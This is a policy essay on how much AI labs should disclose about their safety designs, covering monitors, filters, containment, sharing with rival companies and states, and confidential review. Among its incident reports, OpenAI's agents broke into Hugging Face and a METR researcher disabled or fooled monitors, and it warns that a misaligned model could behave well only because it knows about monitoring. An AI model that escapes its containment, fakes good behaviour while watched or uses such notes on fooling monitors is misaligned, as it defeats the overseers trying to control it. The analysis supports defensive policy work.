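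Researchers have tried to give learned safeguards a secret key. Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018), in *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, proposed a classifier with a secret component. They assumed that attackers knew its structure and training data and could see its outputs, but could not examine the secret part. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) describes a detector that looks for unusual activity inside a model. A key selects which activity counts as unusual, and the defender responds to an attack by changing the key. These schemes show what Kerckhoffs's principle would require of a learned safeguard. They are weak evidence that a lab could meet that requirement today, since they are much older than current frontier models. Carlini and colleagues also warned in 2019 that most published defences of this general kind had soon been found to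 rest on faulty or incomplete tests.

Newer proposals assume that labs will have to keep secret more than a key. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) recommends publishing a system's design, evaluation methods, governance and general hazards, while sharing filter thresholds and red-team prompts only through trusted channels. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) sorts what a lab might show outside evaluators into three levels. The lowest is a list of safety mechanisms. The highest includes thresholds, classifier weights and safety training data, and carries the greatest risk of helping attackers if it leaks.

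That division is sensible, but it falls short of Kerckhoffs's principle because a lab that withholds a classifier's weights is relying partly on a secret it could not quickly replace. Withholding them may still be right, since publication would give attackers the weights immediately and a leak might never happen. The lab should then test the classifier as though attackers already had the weights, and make sure another layer of defense would limit the harm if they did.

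*Publish Your Threat Models!* (2025) takes the stricter view that any sound threat model should be safe to publish once the designer has removed private information. A threat model is an account of which attackers and attacks a designer has planned for. The paper also argues that reluctance to publish often points to a part of the system that needs work. This is a useful check for conventional software, but for a learned safeguard, the reluctance may point to a weakness that nobody yet knows how to remove. The lab would learn where it needs another layer of protection, but would have no reason to tell attackers about the gap.

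### Who gains more from publication

Attackers and defenders can learn from the same document, so its effect on security depends on which group gains more. Scholars of international relations call the relative ease of attacking and defending the "offence-defence balance". In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply the idea to published research and argue that AI researchers had too readily borrowed the case for openness from computer security.

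Their example was the dispute over GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI initially held back the largest version because it feared that people would use the model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied that malicious groups could build such a model anyway, that defenders needed to study the threat, and that secrecy doesn't work as a defense. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced a version of GPT-2 and published it to show that the delay was pointless.

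Shevlane and Dafoe answer that disclosure works well for software flaws for reasons that may not apply in other fields. Programmers can often write a fix within weeks, the fix usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw without help, so publishing it gives them less new information.

Locksmiths and computer security researchers had different habits of disclosure, partly because locks took much longer to fix than software. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a weakness in master-key systems, in which one key opens every door in a building. He wrote that the only simple and complete remedy was to stop using such systems. Owners could not do that as quickly as they could install a software update, and locksmiths accused him of acting irresponsibly.

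Shevlane and Dafoe predict who gains from a publication by first asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. The attackers who benefit most are in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the research but not to discover it themselves. A well-funded intelligence agency might learn little from a published filter design, and an amateur might not understand it, but a competent criminal group could gain a lot. For defenders, the main questions are how many more people will work on the problem, whether an effective solution exists, and how much it costs to put in place.

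They conclude tentatively that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. But they were mainly concerned with research that people could use as a tool for harm, such as a system that imitates voices. Defending against that would require millions of people to stop trusting familiar voices. A safeguard on a lab's own servers is much easier to change, because the lab can install a new version for every user at once. This part of their argument therefore gives little reason not to publish how a lab protects a model that it hosts. It gives more reason not to publish safeguards for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer cannot update copies that other people already have.

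Two of their other points apply directly to safeguards. They say that knowledge of a defence can help an attacker, and give the design of a detection system as an example. They also distinguish a flaw that a superficial change would remove from one built into the fundamentals of a system. A missing connection between an alert and a stop service is superficial in this sense, even if its effects are serious. A filter's tendency to misjudge unfamiliar requests may be closer to fundamental, because the filter can only learn from the examples it has.

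The little evidence on repair times is mixed. The team that built Grover, a model for writing and detecting fake news, found that articles that had once passed its detector remained hard to catch until the researchers trained it on many of them. Retraining can therefore repair a learned detector, but only after the developer has collected enough examples of what it missed. OpenAI took about six to ten weeks to announce Control Room after the failed automatic stop in September, although its pause in training and evaluation reduced the danger for part of that time. A lab that hosts its own model can always protect people from an unrepaired flaw by switching the model off, although this becomes more disruptive as more customers depend on it.

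Later arguments for openness often rely on the record of open-source software. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, early critics feared that open code would help attackers, but openness led people to find more flaws and repair them faster. Hall and colleagues, however, cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's observation that open code improves security only if people study it and its developers fix the problems promptly. They also cite a warning that the people who benefit from open-source software may have too little incentive to maintain it.

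Outsiders would probably study published AI safeguards, because there is already demand for the information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that low transparency makes it harder for independent researchers to examine models and how companies protect them. But researchers also need to be able to test the safeguards. Bommasani and colleagues found that many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research, so outsiders who do it risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 asking for protection from these penalties. A lab that publishes a design but keeps such terms would give attackers an advantage over honest researchers, because attackers ignore the terms.

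### Alignment practices and safeguards

The balance also depends on which part of the safety design a lab publishes. Charnock and colleagues expect that information about alignment practices will generally not reveal specific vulnerabilities. Their examples are constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model to follow a written set of principles, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model judges the answers. But details of a particular classifier, an internal monitoring setup, or the lab's protections against model theft could expose a weakness.

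The difference likely arises because training affects behaviour indirectly. Somebody who reads the principles behind a model learns how its developer wants it to behave, but not which requests training failed on. Even the developer may not know those. A safeguard has a narrower function, and somebody who reads a precise description of it learns what it examines and when it acts.

The distinction has exceptions on both sides. Developers train and evaluate models with numerical measures that stand in for what they want, and Hall and colleagues warn that such a measure is easier to game once people know it, a problem they say has no good parallel in ordinary security. A lab might therefore safely publish the principles it trains a model to follow but withhold the exact test questions. On the other side, a lab can share general facts about its safeguards without much danger. Charnock and colleagues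 list four disclosures about internally used models that they think offer large benefits at little risk. Two of these are which safeguards are in place and how the lab would respond to worrying behaviour.

Of the four levels of detail, a lab can often publish its alignment practices down to the connections and some of the settings. Publishing details of filters and monitors becomes much riskier when the lab gives their settings as well as explaining how they connect. Containment is in between, since the lab can publish its general structure but should keep any gap private until it is fixed.

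Labs also have a motive to call a detail dangerous when it exposes a weak safeguard. Charnock and colleagues observe that developers may be reluctant to disclose stress test results that show their safeguards are inadequate. Outsiders cannot tell whether a lab removed a passage to protect a good filter or to hide a bad one. But labs can withhold details from the public and still share them confidentially with outside reviewers, who have used such access to find flaws that labs missed. Laws that specify the grounds for redaction can also limit what a lab may withhold.

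### A toy model of discovery and repair

A simple calculation shows how the speed of discovery and the speed of repair interact. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose a safeguard has one undiscovered flaw. Honest reporters, including the lab's own staff, find it at a rate of *d* per month, and attackers at a rate of *a* per month. A rate of 0.1 means roughly a one in ten chance of discovery in a given month. Reporters tell only the lab, which takes *T* months to repair the flaw.

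Attackers can get a usable flaw in two ways. They may find it before the reporters do, which has a probability of a/(a+d). Or the reporters may find it first, with a probability of d/(a+d), but the attackers then find it during the repair. The chance of that second discovery is 1 − e^(−aT). The total is:

a/(a+d) + d/(a+d) × (1 − e^(−aT))

Suppose that publication doubles the attackers' rate and, because many more honest people can now examine the design, quadruples the reporters' rate.

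| | Reporters' rate (d) | Attackers' rate (a) | Chance that attackers get a usable flaw, repair in 1 month | Same chance, repair in 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Publication | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.56 |

If the lab takes one month to repair a flaw, attackers have a 37 per cent chance of finding it before the repair is finished when the design is secret, and a 28 per cent chance when it is published. If the repair takes six months, publication raises their chance from 51 to 56 per cent. Reporters still usually find the flaw first, but attackers, searching twice as fast, then have six months to find it before the lab finishes the repair. Publication makes no difference to the attackers' chance when the repair takes about 3.6 months.

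The result depends on publication helping reporters proportionally more than it helps attackers. If publication doubled both rates, each group would be as likely as before to find the flaw first, but attackers would be more likely to find it during the repair, so publication would be worse however quickly the lab worked. It therefore matters whether honest researchers have permission to test what they read about. A lab might also show the design only to vetted researchers. If that raised the reporters' rate to 0.2 and left the attackers' rate at 0.05, the attackers' chance would be 24 per cent with a one-month repair and 41 per cent with a six-month repair, lower than under either policy in the table.

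The model makes several simplifying assumptions:

- Both groups search independently and at constant rates.
- Attackers can use the flaw as soon as they find it, and nobody notices them doing so.
- Every repair works completely and creates no new flaw.
- Publication changes neither the number of flaws nor the time that repair takes.

The last assumption may be biased against publication. A lab that expects outsiders to read its design might build it more carefully, and *Blueprints of Trust* credits openness with faster repairs in open-source software. The third assumption is probably too optimistic about learned safeguards, because a filter trained to catch one kind of request may still let similar requests through.

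The calculation also leaves out how long attackers can use the flaw. If attackers find it first, the reporters need another ten months on average to find it under secrecy, but two and a half months after publication, and repair begins only then. Even when repair takes six months, attackers can use the flaw for an average of 5.9 months under secrecy and 2.9 months after publication, counting cases in which they never succeed. With a one-month repair, the averages are 3.7 and 0.7 months.

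So the better policy depends on the kind of harm as well as the speed of repair. If attackers use a flaw in a filter to produce fraudulent messages, the damage grows with time, and publication does better in this example even when repair is fairly slow. If a flaw lets someone steal a model's weights, repairing it afterwards doesn't undo the theft. The chance that any attack succeeds then matters most, and secrecy does better when repair is slow.

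### The controlled model as a reader

If a safety design is published, the AI model it is meant to control could read it, a possibility with no equivalent in ordinary security. Labs train models on large amounts of public text, so a future model may learn about its own safeguards in training. A model with internet access could also find the published design while it works.

A model whose aims differ from its developer's might behave well because it knows about the lab's monitoring, and the lab might mistake this for good alignment. Publishing detailed monitoring settings would be more concerning than stating generally that the lab monitors its models.

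One reply is that a sufficiently capable model would assume that people were monitoring it even if it hadn't read about the system. If so, publishing that a monitor exists tells the model almost nothing new. The reply is less convincing for the monitor's settings, because a model that assumes it is being monitored still doesn't know how the monitor works. It also doesn't apply to less capable models that might not think of monitoring unless they had read about it.

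Labs could partly address this by keeping such texts out of training data. They could agree on a standard marker for documents about safeguards, so that developers' software could detect and remove them before training. This would take little effort and leave the documents available to human readers. But news articles and forum posts repeat what labs publish, usually without any marker, and some developers might ignore the agreement. Labs would also have to block access to the documents for models that can search the web. Filtering would probably work best for detailed technical documents that exist in only a few places. For widely reported facts, a lab should assume that its models will learn them and test its safeguards accordingly.

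## Sharing designs with rival companies and rival states

A lab could share a safety design with its rivals by publishing it or by showing it to them in confidence. Rival developers have little reason to attack one another's safeguards, and they employ people who could build a good safeguard from a description. But they are also the readers a lab most wants to hide its methods from, and some of them work in countries that the lab's government regards as adversaries.

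### The case for sharing

One lab's accident can harm everyone else, which is a reason to share safety designs with rivals. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face had no control over how OpenAI contained them. This is a stronger argument for sharing than the fact that safety designs are what economists call "non-rival", meaning one person can use them without leaving less for anybody else. All software is non-rival, and companies don't usually give theirs to competitors.

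In an invented example, four careful labs each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a given year, and a careless fifth lab has a 10 per cent chance. If the accidents are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 13.5 per cent. If the careful labs shared a design that halved the fifth lab's risk, that chance would fall to 8.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if they made their own systems perfectly safe.

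The calculation assumes that the careless lab installs the design properly, which it may well fail to do. It also leaves out the risk that if all five labs ran the same monitor, anyone who found a blind spot in it could exploit it at all five. Labs that share a design should therefore test it separately and keep some safeguards of their own.

### What a design reveals about capability

The commercial objection to sharing a safety design is that it may contain methods a rival could use to build a better model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for safety, but it also improves the model's performance.

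Tests can also reveal ways to improve a model. To find out the worst a model could do, an evaluator has to get its best performance out of it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and that some developers now build the instruction into their products. A lab that shared a new technique of this kind for testing would also be giving its rivals a way to improve their models.

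Other components reveal much less. A rough ranking, from most to least commercially valuable, would be:

| Part of the design | What a rival could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Alignment practices | Training methods that may also make a model more useful |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Ways to get better performance from a model, and a score to aim for |
| Monitoring | How the lab reads its model's internal activity, and what work it gives its agents |
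| Filters | Little about how to build a model, though the training examples may show what customers ask for |
| Containment | How the lab arranges its computers |
| Human response | Who answers alerts and how quickly |

The order is nearly the reverse for attackers, who would learn more from the details of filters and monitors than from alignment practices. A lab could therefore reasonably share with other labs some safeguards that it would not publish, if it trusted those labs to keep the details secret, but the risk of a leak grows with each company that holds a filter's settings.

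Commercial secrecy can also encourage labs to develop safeguards, because a lab that had to share every new one with competitors might wait for somebody else to pay for the research. This risk is smaller for safeguards that a lab needs for its own models. OpenAI expanded its monitoring because its agents had attacked another company, and it would have had the same reason even if it had expected to give the design away.

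### Design costs and running costs

Sharing a safeguard's design spares the recipient much of the design work, but the recipient still needs the resources to run it. OpenAI's expanded monitoring, for example, needs about 20 per cent as much computing as the work it supervises, though OpenAI said in August 2026 that the figure varied substantially between types of work.

A rival that received the whole design free would still need about 20 units of computing to monitor every 100 units that its agents used. If it had only 100 units in total, about 83 would go to the agents and 17 to the monitors, so it would lose a sixth of its agents' work for as long as it ran the monitors.

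Monitoring would increase a whole company's computing by a smaller percentage, because only some of its work needs to be monitored. In August OpenAI required monitoring for training and evaluations that involved tools, if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for any use of Astra with tools. If such work took up 40 per cent of a lab's computing, monitoring it would add 8 per cent to the total.

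The value of a free design depends on the size of the lab that receives it. Suppose designing a monitoring system costs $10 million, an invented figure, and running it costs 20 per cent of what the lab spends on the monitored work.

| Yearly spending on monitored work | Yearly cost of running the monitor | First-year cost if the lab designs its own | First-year cost with a free design | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
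| $5 million | $1 million | $11 million | $1 million | 91% |
| $50 million | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million | 50% |
| $500 million | $100 million | $110 million | $100 million | 9% |

A free design would hardly change the cost of safety for the largest labs, but it could determine whether a small developer with a capable model has any serious monitoring.

The table leaves out the work of adapting the design. The first stage of OpenAI's monitoring reads the model's internal activity, and a classifier trained on one model's activity would not normally work on another's, so a rival would have to train its own. It would also have to fit the system to its existing research, which took OpenAI a lot of work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the jobs one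 at a time to decide which could safely resume. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

Some of what OpenAI learned would be very easy to share. It admitted that its earlier monitoring had focused on the work it considered most dangerous and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. Another lab could read this and check its own monitoring for the same gap that week, without copying any of OpenAI's system.

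### Whether cheaper safety speeds up rivals

Critics could still object that sharing designs helps competitors move faster. If a rival would otherwise have spent six months developing a monitor before training its next model, a free design might let it start training several months sooner. The lab that paid for the research would lose some of its lead, and more powerful models might arrive before anyone was ready for them.

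Sharing a monitor design can speed a rival up or slow it down, depending on what the rival would have done otherwise. A careful rival would have built its own monitor, so sharing saves it time. If a careless rival that would have run its agents unmonitored adopts the design, it loses up to a sixth of their work and slows down. Sharing is therefore most useful with careless rivals, though they are also the least likely to want the design.

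A careless rival also has a reason to refuse a free design, since a lab that skipped the monitoring could get a fifth more agent work from the same computers. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the overhead, so it was bearing the cost itself. Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, so OpenAI could not count on a close competitor losing the same amount of time. The labs that matter most would probably adopt a shared design only if a law or their customers required monitoring.

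Bucknall and colleagues separate two worries that people often combine: that joint safety work will advance AI capabilities everywhere, and that it will help a rival catch up with the leader. A company or government in the lead may care most about losing its advantage. For everyone else, the first worry may be more serious, and it isn't specific to sharing. Bucknall and colleagues note that if safety research would also produce dangerous capabilities, that could be a reason not to do it even alone.

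The race argument is harder to answer if safeguards determine which labs may continue, as they would under the limits that OpenAI proposed in November 2026. A lab that shared its safeguards would then be helping its rivals qualify to continue. The main loss would be commercial if the safeguards were sufficient, but if they only appeared to be, several labs would go ahead with the same inadequate safeguards.

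### Competition law

Competition law restricts agreements between rival companies, and authorities are suspicious when competitors exchange information about prices, costs or product plans. Labs usually don't need to avoid all discussion of safety with each other for this reason, though their lawyers might advise it. In 2014 the US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission addressed a similar question in a joint statement on companies sharing information about cyber threats. They said that properly designed sharing was unlikely to break competition law, because the information is usually technical, unlike the pricing and business plans that make collusion easier.

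A European case shows how technical cooperation between rivals can become illegal. Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group met regularly to discuss cleaning diesel exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. In 2021 the European Commission found that they had agreed on the size of the fluid tanks and had avoided competing to clean the exhaust better than the law required. It fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million in total, but did not fine Daimler because it had revealed the cartel. The Commission did not object to the companies standardising the opening for refilling the tank or jointly developing software to control the dose.

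Sharing a working monitor would be similar to the carmakers' joint development of dosing software. If the labs also agreed that none of them would monitor more than 20 per cent of its agents' sessions, they would be repeating the carmakers' offence. They could reduce the risk by sending engineers rather than sales staff to meetings and removing release dates and customers' names from what they exchange. They could also offer the design to smaller developers on the same terms, so that sharing did not become a way for the largest labs to shut others out.

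Agreements to slow down limit what companies produce, so they are legally riskier than agreements to share. Labs that privately agreed to OpenAI's proposed limits might need an exemption, but government-imposed limits would largely avoid the problem.

### What companies already share

The largest example of sharing in 2026 came from the chipmaker Nvidia, which launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September. The platform is designed to keep AI agents within limits set by the organisations that use them. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) describes its two main parts. OpenShell is open-source software that runs each agent in an isolated environment and controls which files, networks and other resources the agent can reach. Sentry is a watchdog that runs on separate hardware between the agent and its AI model, so it can observe and stop the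 agent without depending on the agent's own software.

Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* reports that a supervisor attached to each OpenShell environment checks the agent's outgoing requests against the rules. A person can approve or reject requests for extra permissions. Nvidia says that Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds.

Anyone can copy the code of Nvidia's OpenShell, but each operator writes its own rules about what an agent may do. Nvidia therefore shares the code and leaves the settings private, much as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends.

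The platform also shows that a design can be free but still cost money to run. OpenShell is free, and other companies can extend it to chips from Arm and Intel. Nvidia says OpenShell adds little overhead on Nvidia processors. Sentry, however, needs supported Nvidia hardware, which costs money. Nvidia can give away the software partly because safer agents may help it sell more chips. A lab that gave its competitors a similar system would have no chips to sell alongside it.

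More than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, were working with the platform at launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine. That shows interest, but "working with" may mean anything from full use to a trial. ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack* notes that OpenAI was not on the list of supporters. The headline's claim comes from an Nvidia executive, who told reporters the platform could have stopped the breach if labs had used it early in evaluating models. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, and had since bought Hugging Face. A convincing test would run the original agents, or equally capable ones, against the platform, with the results published.

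Even if the claim is true, Nvidia has shared only part of a safety design. The platform covers containment and some monitoring, but not training the model to behave well, choosing which rules an operator should set, or arguing that the result is safe enough for a particular model.

The Frontier Model Forum gives labs a more private channel. In March 2025 it announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. Competitors can learn from this information what to defend against, but not necessarily how to build the defence. The forum's technical report on mitigations comes closer to sharing designs, though it mostly doesn't explain how any one company's system works.

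In August OpenAI said it intended to involve outside organisations and share more of what it learned, and described alignment as a problem for the whole field. Its later publications on containment and Control Room gave competitors useful descriptions of how some components connect, but competitors would still have to write the code and choose the settings.

### The nuclear precedent

Governments have shared safety technology with adversaries before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues take the case from Jeffrey Ding's article *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). They say the exchange was possible because both countries could see that they would benefit from preventing accidental escalation, and because the early devices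 were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

The analogy works best for simple safeguards that are separate from the model. A service that shuts down research jobs doesn't make a model more capable, just as a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. Engineers can explain the general design without handing over the keys that control it. The country that shares the design also benefits, because an AI agent that escapes from a foreign lab could attack computers anywhere.

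Sharing works much less well for alignment practices, which may improve a rival's model as well as make it safer. Complex safeguards are also harder to transfer. A monitor with several learned stages needs adaptation, testing and trained staff, so a written description may not be enough to get it working. The United States exchanged nuclear security techniques with China from 1994 to 1999 and with Russia from 1994 to 2005. If AI safeguards required contact between engineers over similar periods, each side would have more opportunities to learn things the other had not meant to share.

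The incentives also differ. A government that already has nuclear weapons loses little by fitting locks to them, but an AI developer that adopts OpenAI's monitoring gives up part of its computing power every day. The developer might therefore accept the design, announce that it had done so, and quietly switch the system off to save money. The country that supplied the design would need some way to check that the system was still running.

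### Where rival states could cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues consider this problem across four areas of technical AI safety. Besides the two worries about capabilities, they ask whether cooperation would expose other sensitive information or give a rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They conclude that rivals could more easily cooperate on verification research and writing shared protocols than on building infrastructure or on evaluations.

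Verification means checking a claim, such as how much computing a developer used to train a model, and it need not reveal anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare it with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A similar arrangement might confirm that a monitor was running in a foreign data centre without showing inspectors what the monitored model was doing.

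Verification has risks of its own. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware or security while checking something else, and a country that helped write the checking software could build in a secret way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people who find flaws. However, the methods for verifying how developers use their computers are still at an early stage.

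Protocols are written procedures and standards, including safety frameworks. They are easier to share because they mostly record what all sides already know. Bucknall and colleagues think that countries could even agree on standards for protecting model weights while keeping their own security measures secret. But countries also use standards to favour their own companies, and an agreement may be easy to reach partly because it is vague. A protocol that requires "adequate monitoring" would commit a lab to much less than one that sets a deadline for responding to alerts.

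Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use the same computers and software to build more powerful AI. Evaluations can reveal what makes a model dangerous, and a test of cyberattacks on a country's infrastructure may require details of that infrastructure. Bucknall and colleagues make an exception for tests of monitoring and control systems, which they think rivals could work on together without the same risk of advancing each other's capabilities. Two countries could, for instance, agree on a set of harmless staged incidents and each report how many its monitors caught.

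Bucknall and colleagues compare the risks of each kind of cooperation but don't try to measure the benefits, so the safest areas may not be the most useful. Sharing a detailed monitor might prevent more harm than agreeing on a protocol, even if governments found the sharing much harder to accept.

### The US-China dialogue

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, though the U.S. statement uses the term "super intelligence". Both say the talks will cover risks and benefits and that another exchange is planned for November. Neither quoted passage mentions sharing safety designs. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) reports that the announcement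 did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

On 10 November, a week before the US and Chinese leaders were due to meet in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of the technology (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). General advice on testing would count as a protocol, one of the easier areas for cooperation. The tests themselves, and the techniques for drawing out a model's most dangerous abilities, would be much more sensitive.

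Specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation. Trump has said he doesn't want the United States to share its lead with China. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allowed. If he is right, a deal to make nearly all frontier research public is a very distant prospect.

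The incident channel could still carry some useful safety information. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its major AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

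The Hugging Face break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but might not meet Chan's, because no hospital or power supply failed. A channel limited to disasters would help the two governments avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, while one that also covered unauthorised access could warn labs about a failure before it caused a disaster elsewhere. Once the lab responsible had fixed the fault, a notice identifying in general terms which safeguard had failed would let developers in the other country check their own systems for the same problem.

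## Confidential access for researchers, auditors and governments

A lab that won't publish a filter's settings, or give them to a competitor, can still show them to a few outsiders in confidence. Under this tiered disclosure, the public gets a general account of the safeguards, while researchers, auditors and governments get enough detail to test them. In the toy model of discovery and repair, tiered disclosure left attackers with a smaller chance of getting a usable flaw than either secrecy or publication did. But the public then has to trust the reviewers, so it needs to know what they saw and whether they were free to report it.

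### Three levels of information

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) mainly covers tests of what a model could do if misused, but one part divides information about safeguards into minimal, substantial and comprehensive levels. The last column of the table is slightly more specific about leaks than the paper, which discusses them mostly in general terms.

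| Level | What the lab shares | What an evaluator can do with it | What attackers could learn from a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | A list of safeguards, and the kinds of incident and vulnerability that the lab tracks | Understand the general approach and see which problems the lab is looking for | Little that would help them get past a safeguard |
| Substantial | The structure of filters and monitors, the logic behind refusals, and figures on how well each one works | Look for gaps in coverage and check whether the monitoring is strong enough | Which safeguards perform worst, and on what |
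| Comprehensive | The classifiers themselves, the safety training data, and the rules on what staff can access | Test specific weaknesses directly and judge the lab's internal procedures | Exact details that would help them develop better attacks |

The paper mentions filter thresholds at both the substantial and the comprehensive levels. They are hard to assign to one level because attackers could use them, but evaluators need them to judge how many harmful requests will get through.

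Information is only one of the things an evaluator needs. The paper combines it with access to the model and with time to form three overall access levels:

- At Access Level 1, evaluators can question the model and read its reasoning but can't look inside it. They can also use versions without the usual refusals and filters. They have at least 20 business days.
- Access Level 2 also lets them train the model further on their own data, see how likely it thinks each possible next token is, and see how the filters respond.
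- Access Level 3 gives them full access to the model's internal activity and to the filters, along with thresholds and safety training data, for more than 20 business days.

Access Level 1 already includes most of the substantial information about safeguards, and Access Level 2 adds nothing further about them. The paper bases this on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which expects outside evaluators to assess whether safeguards work, something they could hardly do from a list of safeguards alone. The paper considers Access Level 2 "clearly within reach" for frontier labs because the labs could manage the remaining security risks with existing tools and contracts.

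Evaluators have often had much less time than this. They got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper points out that extra information is little use without time to study it. Time was also short in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI first gave the three outside researchers two days on site, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

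A rough calculation shows why they needed the help. If each record of an agent's work takes 20 minutes to read, three people working eight hours a day for six days can read 432. If they choose those records at random and find nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 0.7 per cent of all the records contain misbehaviour. At the invented lab described earlier, whose agents run 100,000 sessions per shift, almost 700 of those sessions could still contain misbehaviour. Reviewers therefore need software to direct them to suspicious records, but if they use the lab's own monitor, they may miss the same misbehaviour it missed.

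Even comprehensive information would leave out part of a full safety design. The paper's list doesn't specifically include how an alert reaches someone who can stop the model, how many alerts each person handles, or what happens when a component fails. In September 2026, an evaluator could have had OpenAI's classifiers and all their training data without discovering that the automatic stop didn't work.

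### Reports on internal models

The later paper by Charnock and colleagues covers some of what is missing. It proposes 15 questions that labs should answer about the models they use for important internal work, such as AI research and writing training code.

| Category | What the lab would report |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models are related to public ones and where their abilities differ; scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research; the share of the computing used to run models internally that goes to them |
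| Usage | The tasks they do; how long they work without human direction; what proportion of changes to the training system a human expert reviews, and how |
| Safety mitigations | Which safeguards are in place; how the lab has stress-tested them; results of tests for misalignment and for how easily people can monitor the model |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; rules and reporting channels for staff; which worrying behaviour the lab looks for and how it plans to respond; how it reviews its practices; who has access |

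Charnock and colleagues would start with four of these: the planned response to worrying behaviour, the differences in ability between internal and public models, the safeguards in place, and the proportion of training changes that experts review. They chose the last because an error or deliberate sabotage in training code could carry over into the next model. For the other three, they argue largely that labs already report similar information or will soon have to. The list therefore reflects ease of disclosure as well as importance, and it omits stress tests, which would give outsiders more evidence of whether the safeguards work.

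The answers would go into two reports. The public would get a general one, with some passages redacted. Evaluators such as METR, or regulators such as the EU's AI Office and California's Office of Emergency Services, would get a more detailed one in confidence. Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the lab significantly changes how it uses its models.

Confidentiality can make a report more honest, since a lab that must publish every embarrassing result has a reason not to look for any, but it doesn't ensure that the report is true. Charnock and colleagues accept that outsiders can't easily confirm a lab's claims without access to its models and systems, but they think labs have little incentive to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. This is somewhat optimistic, because a written record deters false claims only if somebody will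 eventually be able to compare it with the facts. That is a reason to let reviewers inspect the systems as well as read about them.

### What reviewers have found

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI gave two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, access to non-public classifiers. The labs also shared details of how the safeguards were structured, known vulnerabilities, and the classifiers' scores. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both bodies as voluntary. Charnock and colleagues report that the government testers found three kinds of weakness, including universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of harmful requests. The labs used the results to strengthen their safeguards. This is how confidential access should work, though the accounts come mainly from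 the labs, which had an interest in presenting the exercise as a success.

METR has tested the monitoring that labs use on their own agents. In early 2026 its researcher David Rein spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to defeat part of its monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that Rein, playing a misbehaving model, could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and planning. METR concluded that current models, which need to write out their reasoning to do difficult work, would find it very hard to do what he did.

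Either part of that result would mislead on its own. Someone told only about the one person who beat the monitors in three weeks would think the monitors were nearly useless, and Anthropic could truthfully have announced only that an outside expert thought current models were unlikely to beat them. The expert's judgment also depends on models revealing their plans in their reasoning, which later models may not do.

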